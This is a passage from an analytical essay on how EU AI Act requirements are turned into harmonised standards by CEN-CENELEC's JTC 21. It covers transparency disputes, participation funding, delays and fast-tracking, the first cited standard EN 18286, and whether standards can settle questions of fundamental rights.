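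The Commission made a fair case for industry's presence in its reply of February 2026. Turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes engineers who know the systems, and companies will be the main users of the resulting standards. Members of the Commission's expert groups must also declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude anyone whose employer sells AI, but a register of affiliations would exclude nobody. The need for engineers also doesn't determine how many there should be, or give them special authority over questions such as how large a gap between men and women an employer may tolerate.

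The Commission argues that a draft has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites the finished standard, so the public's right to see the law does not extend to drafts, agendas or minutes. It adds that releasing preparatory material would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, whose national members sell standards. This commercial argument is weaker for a list of participants' employers than for a draft, because the list could not substitute for the standard. Under the committee's code of conduct, participants must also not reveal who said what, or who they work for, without consent. This may help an engineer concede a point that her employer dislikes, but it also hides which employers get their way.

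In a statement annexed to the reply, CEN and CENELEC point to a public enquiry in which any interested party can comment on a finished draft through a national body. For AI, they say they have gone beyond their usual practice, with a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter on inclusiveness that ETUC coordinates and about 500 people receive. However, ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) states that all ongoing projects "are subject to confidentiality requirements" and refers readers to their national standards body for details.

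The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not fully satisfied. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that the EU's Court of Justice had found an overriding public interest in disclosing finished harmonised standards but had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. She asked for a meeting about what the Commission could legally require of the standards bodies.

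The European Ombudsman's decision of 25 November 2026, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration. Anjinho accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account, that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and that it was working to increase civil society's participation. She also encouraged it to use the means it has to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. The campaigners' complaint about secrecy largely stands, since she would hardly have pressed for more transparency if she had thought there was enough.

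### Attending, drafting and voting

Whether grants and training change who decides depends on the stage of the work. Experts first draft a standard in a working group, interested parties comment in the public enquiry, and then the national standards bodies vote. A liaison organisation at European level can speak and comment, but "Only national standards bodies can vote", according to the Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Now that the AI Act has been politically agreed, what's next*. The article also describes how even those admitted struggle with registration requirements, too many documents and the conduct of meetings. Training can help with all of these, and a grant can pay for time to read the documents.

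The Commission also funds civil society and small-business groups separately from Walshe's programmes. It reports giving ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year, ECOS €833,000, ETUC €366,000, and Small Business Standards, which represents SMEs, €1.65 million. The total of about €4.2 million a year is more than StandICT.eu offered in all ten calls combined, but it covers all the groups' standards work, not only AI. ANEC has experts in every JTC 21 working group. ECOS mostly monitors the AI work without joining the technical discussions, so funding does not guarantee active participation in a given field.

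These organisations told the Commission's evaluators that fragmented participation at national level weakens their influence in Europe. This is to be expected, since most of the support goes to organisations in Brussels while national bodies hold the votes. A consumer group that wants to change a country's vote has to persuade that country's mirror committee, and doing this across Europe would require people in many capitals. An individual expert who already sits on a national committee is better placed, and StandICT.eu's grants could pay for that kind of work.

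People without a vote can still influence a standard while it is being drafted. Committees have to resolve substantial objections, so someone in the room with a well-prepared objection can change the text before any country votes on it. Small firms have done fairly well at this stage. Tantar convenes the working group that is writing the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and the Commission counts the group as one led by Small Business Standards. A convenor is supposed to guide the group towards agreement, not impose a view, but she can make sure that it deals with a small firm's objection. The unions, through ETUC, chair the task group on inclusiveness, which ETUC and Small Business Standards initiated in 2023. That group surveys the experts, proposes improvements and helps produce the newsletter, but does not write the standards for the Act.

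Grants and training have therefore helped some people move from attending meetings to drafting standards, more visibly among SMEs than in civil society. They have not changed who votes, which would take new rules. In *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), ANEC and the European consumers' organisation BEUC asked the EU to amend its 2012 regulation on standardisation and made recommendations on civil society participation in all European standards. By October 2026 the Commission had proposed a full replacement. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, welcomes the proposal on behalf of OpenForum Europe, a think tank that promotes open technology, and lists new transparency and inclusivity requirements among its main elements. The EU's legislators still have to approve it.

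## The EU AI Act as a test of the argument

In Walshe's formula, producers build standards into their products and citizens get trust in return. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, turns something close to this into law by giving harmonised standards legal weight. The Act is therefore the largest practical test so far of the idea that standards make trustworthy AI workable. This comparison is an outside interpretation, not Walshe's own view of the Act.

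### How a legal requirement becomes a standard

The Act places its heaviest duties on the providers of high-risk systems, meaning the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name. Some systems are high-risk because people use them in areas such as hiring, education, credit, policing or border control. Others are high-risk because they are safety components in products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices.

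The legal requirements are broad. For instance, training data must be "sufficiently representative", and a system must reach an "appropriate level of accuracy". An engineer cannot test for either without knowing whom the data should represent and which errors matter. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply that detail.

The process starts when the Commission requests standards from CEN and CENELEC. For the AI Act, it requested them in ten areas: risk management, datasets, logging (automatic record keeping), transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. JTC 21 then writes the drafts. The Commission says its officials attend the committee's meetings but do not draft. After CEN and CENELEC publish a standard, the Commission reviews it and, if it accurately reflects the law, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. An annex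 to the standard shows which clause covers which legal requirement.

Citation creates the presumption of conformity. If an authority doubts a provider that has followed the cited standard, the authority has "to disprove conformity", in the Commission's words. A provider may comply in some other way, but then it has to show that it does. The presumption covers only the requirements that the standard addresses, so following a standard on quality management doesn't create a presumption that a company's training data complies.

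### When a provider may check itself

Under Article 43 of the Act, providers in most of the sensitive areas, including hiring, check their own systems before sale, whether or not they have used harmonised standards. So the vendor of the small firm's hiring tool would need no outside approval.

Biometric systems, such as face recognition, are the exception. Their provider may check the system itself only if it has fully applied harmonised standards, or substitute rules from the Commission, that cover the requirements for the system. Otherwise the check must be done by a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has approved.

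AI built into a regulated product goes through that product's usual procedure. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, explains that including a high-risk AI component does not automatically mean a notified body must assess the product. The manufacturer can still rely on harmonised standards instead if the product's own law allows it.

Many systems will therefore affect people before anyone outside the company has examined them. This makes the text of the standards matter a good deal, more than it does for a voluntary certificate, which at least involves a visit from an auditor.

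### The timetable since 2023

The Commission made its request in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, so JTC 21 began work on requirements that legislators were still changing. CEN and CENELEC missed the April 2025 deadline for the standards. A renewed request in June 2025 gave them until August, which they also missed, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated 21 October 2026). Two more months was unlikely to be enough, because a public consultation alone takes longer.

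In autumn 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC stopped JTC 21 from taking on new projects unrelated to the Commission's request. Then, in mid-October, they asked it to form a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The regular working groups would see these drafts for final comments. The boards also allowed a standard to skip its last formal vote if the public enquiry went well, though comments from the enquiry would then have to wait for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The boards aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

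Several committee members objected, warning that the measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences, according to the law firm CMS's note *Speed vs Safety* (2025). The fast-tracked drafts covered trustworthiness, datasets and bias, the subjects on which agreement was hardest to reach. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) says the committee's chair responded with an implementation plan that took the experts' concerns into account.

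The objectors had a point, because a standard could take effect with known criticisms still unanswered, and companies following it would be presumed to comply with the Act in the meantime. CEN and CENELEC kept the public enquiry, an important safeguard, but it is less useful to those who comment if their comments can only affect a later edition.

EN 18286, on quality management, was the first draft to reach enquiry. Its working group had agreed on the text unanimously, and the consultation closed on 22 January 2026. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* records that a formal approval vote closed on 11 June, so CEN and CENELEC seem not to have used the shortcut for this standard. The other drafts moved more slowly. In December 2025, JTC 21 expected the first part of its trustworthiness standard to go to enquiry on 23 January, but it went on 28 May.

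Meanwhile, in November 2025, the Commission proposed applying the high-risk rules only once standards and other support were available. The amending regulation of 8 July 2026 postponed the rules to fixed dates. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the rules for the sensitive areas were due to apply. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027, a delay of sixteen months, and the rules for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028, a delay of a year.

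In the recitals, where they give their reasons for the regulation, the legislators say that late standards and late preparations by national authorities both made the burden on companies heavier than expected. JTC 21 is therefore not solely to blame. The postponement supports Walshe on one point, because the legislators evidently thought companies would struggle to apply the requirements without standards. But it also made the people these systems screen or score wait longer for the law's protection.

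### What exists in December 2026

The EU has cited only one harmonised standard for the Act in its Official Journal, according to the European Parliament's October update. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, dates the citation of EN 18286 to 14 October 2026. In July, *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité, listed 18 published JTC 21 documents and 35 still in development, including most of the standards the Commission had requested.

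The table combines that list with iTeh Standards' catalogue entries for *prEN 18282* and *prEN 18229-1* and the German consultation dates in DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

| Subject | Document | Latest recorded stage |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Cited 14 October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | German consultation closed 11 November 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Enquiry from 7 May 2026 |
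| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Enquiry from 28 May 2026 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | In development, July 2026 |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | In development, July 2026 |
| Datasets | prEN 18284 | In development, July 2026 |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | In development, July 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development, July 2026 |

The finished standard, EN 18286, sets requirements for the quality management systems of organisations in any sector that provide AI systems, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). The Commission had asked for it because the aims of ISO/IEC 42001 did not match the Act's. This qualifies Walshe's advice to collaborate and avoid duplication, since two standards on similar subjects may both be necessary if one serves a company's own goals and the other serves a law that protects people outside the company.

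Nothing yet gives a presumption of conformity for the systems themselves. If that were still true in December 2027, every provider of a biometric system would need a notified body, unless the Commission had issued its own rules. Time is short for some subjects. The logging standard, for example, is forecast for publication on 30 May 2027, according to its catalogue entry. EN 18286 took about three months from adoption to citation. At that pace, the logging standard would be cited in the Official Journal around the start of September, leaving companies three months to adapt.

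### Is consensus too slow for AI?

Almost three and a half years passed between the Commission's request and the first citation, which was for the standard that depends least on technology. A company's rules on who approves a product can stay the same when it changes its model, but its cybersecurity has to keep up with attackers' new methods. SC 42 has also struggled to keep basic vocabulary up to date. It approved its amendment on generative AI about three years after ChatGPT appeared, and was only then planning one on agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own.

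A defender of standards could reply that consensus caused only part of the delay. ETUC reported in December 2025 that Commission representatives at JTC 21's plenary meeting the previous month had attributed the delay largely to a shortage of technical expertise. The working group on datasets was asking for more contributions. A faster vote would also not have fixed the cybersecurity draft, which failed to match the law. The Commission had found it inadequate and listed improvements, which led to a comprehensive rewrite.

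This explanation fits the education report Walshe co-signed, which says Europe has too few standards experts. The European Commission says StandICT.eu has distributed over €7 million to more than 900 experts, and that its next call will focus on AI and harmonised standards. That call will come late for drafts already in public enquiry but could help with revisions.

The need for consensus did slow the work on risk management. Experts filed more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of the draft, and the working group had to go through them. Some of this delay was probably worthwhile, because the draft covers risks to fundamental rights as well as to safety, and a quick agreement among those present would have left the hardest disagreements for courts to discover later.

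The law also has faster tools than standards. As adopted in 2024, Article 41 lets the Commission write "common specifications" if standards are late or do too little for fundamental rights, and these carry the same presumption of conformity. Legislators can also ban a practice outright, as they did in the amending regulation with AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. That ban has applied since 2 December 2026, without waiting for a standard. The case for consensus is therefore strongest where many companies must do a similar thing in a similar way for years, and weaker where a danger is new and obvious.

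For general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, the Commission had not requested any standards by October 2026 and pointed companies to a voluntary code of practice, which brings no presumption of conformity. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google said they were working to create a standards body, after DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis had proposed one. Three companies that build similar models can agree faster than delegations from dozens of countries, and they have the expertise that JTC 21 lacks. But the consensus Walshe defends has authority because people could have objected, and here the companies that must follow the rules would also choose who may object. Unless the new body gives outsiders a real part in its decisions, its documents will be closer to an industry code than to official standards. They would also carry no presumption of conformity under the AI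 Act, which reserves it for European harmonised standards and the Commission's own specifications.

### Can a standard settle a question of rights?

Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell raise a different objection in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (2024). They argue that standards suited to product safety cannot settle questions of fundamental rights. Engineers testing a lamp agree that nobody should get an electric shock, and they can measure the current. But rights often conflict, and how much of one to give up for another is a political and legal question that better testing cannot resolve. For example, to find out whether a system disadvantages an ethnic minority, a company may need data on people's ethnicity, which privacy law protects.

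The usual defence is that a standard sets out how to measure and document a system's effects, while legislators and courts decide which effects are acceptable. This is roughly what happened with ethnicity data. Legislators decided that companies may process such data to detect and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary and under safeguards. A standard can then describe how to test for bias.

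The presumption of conformity also does not extend beyond the AI Act's own requirements, so a bank whose system meets every standard under the Act can still lose a discrimination case. The documents it must keep under those standards may even help the other side. Under Article 77, public bodies that enforce fundamental rights can request them.

The trouble with the defence is that choosing a measure can decide the outcome. Suppose a bank's system assesses 1,000 loan applicants from each of two groups. In group A, 800 would repay; in group B, 500 would. The system approves 90% of those who would repay and 10% of those who would not, in both groups:

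Group A: 720 + 20 = 740 approvals

Group B: 450 + 50 = 500 approvals

If the standard requires the bank to compare how the system treats people who would repay, the bank finds no gap, but if it requires a comparison of approval rates, group B's rate is only 0.68 of group A's. Both calculations are correct. They express different ideas of equal treatment, so a committee that prescribes only one has chosen between them, even if it sets no limit. The committee could avoid this by requiring companies to report both figures, leaving the choice to a regulator or a judge.

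JTC 21's draft on bias does not fully resolve the worry. According to ETUC's summary, its scope includes "bias unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer", where the deployer is the organisation that uses the system. The applicants may well object to a bias that suits both. The committee is also preparing a document on assessing effects on fundamental rights, but only as a technical report.

The risk management draft comes closer to the division of work that the defence calls for. According to DIN's *AI Risk Management*, it requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The committee has avoided deciding how much discrimination or danger people should accept. But in practice the provider decides first, and a court may review that decision only years later, if someone sues. If the Commission cites the standard in this form,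 an authority that finds a provider's criteria too lenient will have to rebut the presumption of conformity before it can enforce stricter ones under the Act. That would be much easier if regulators issued guidance on acceptable levels before the rules apply.
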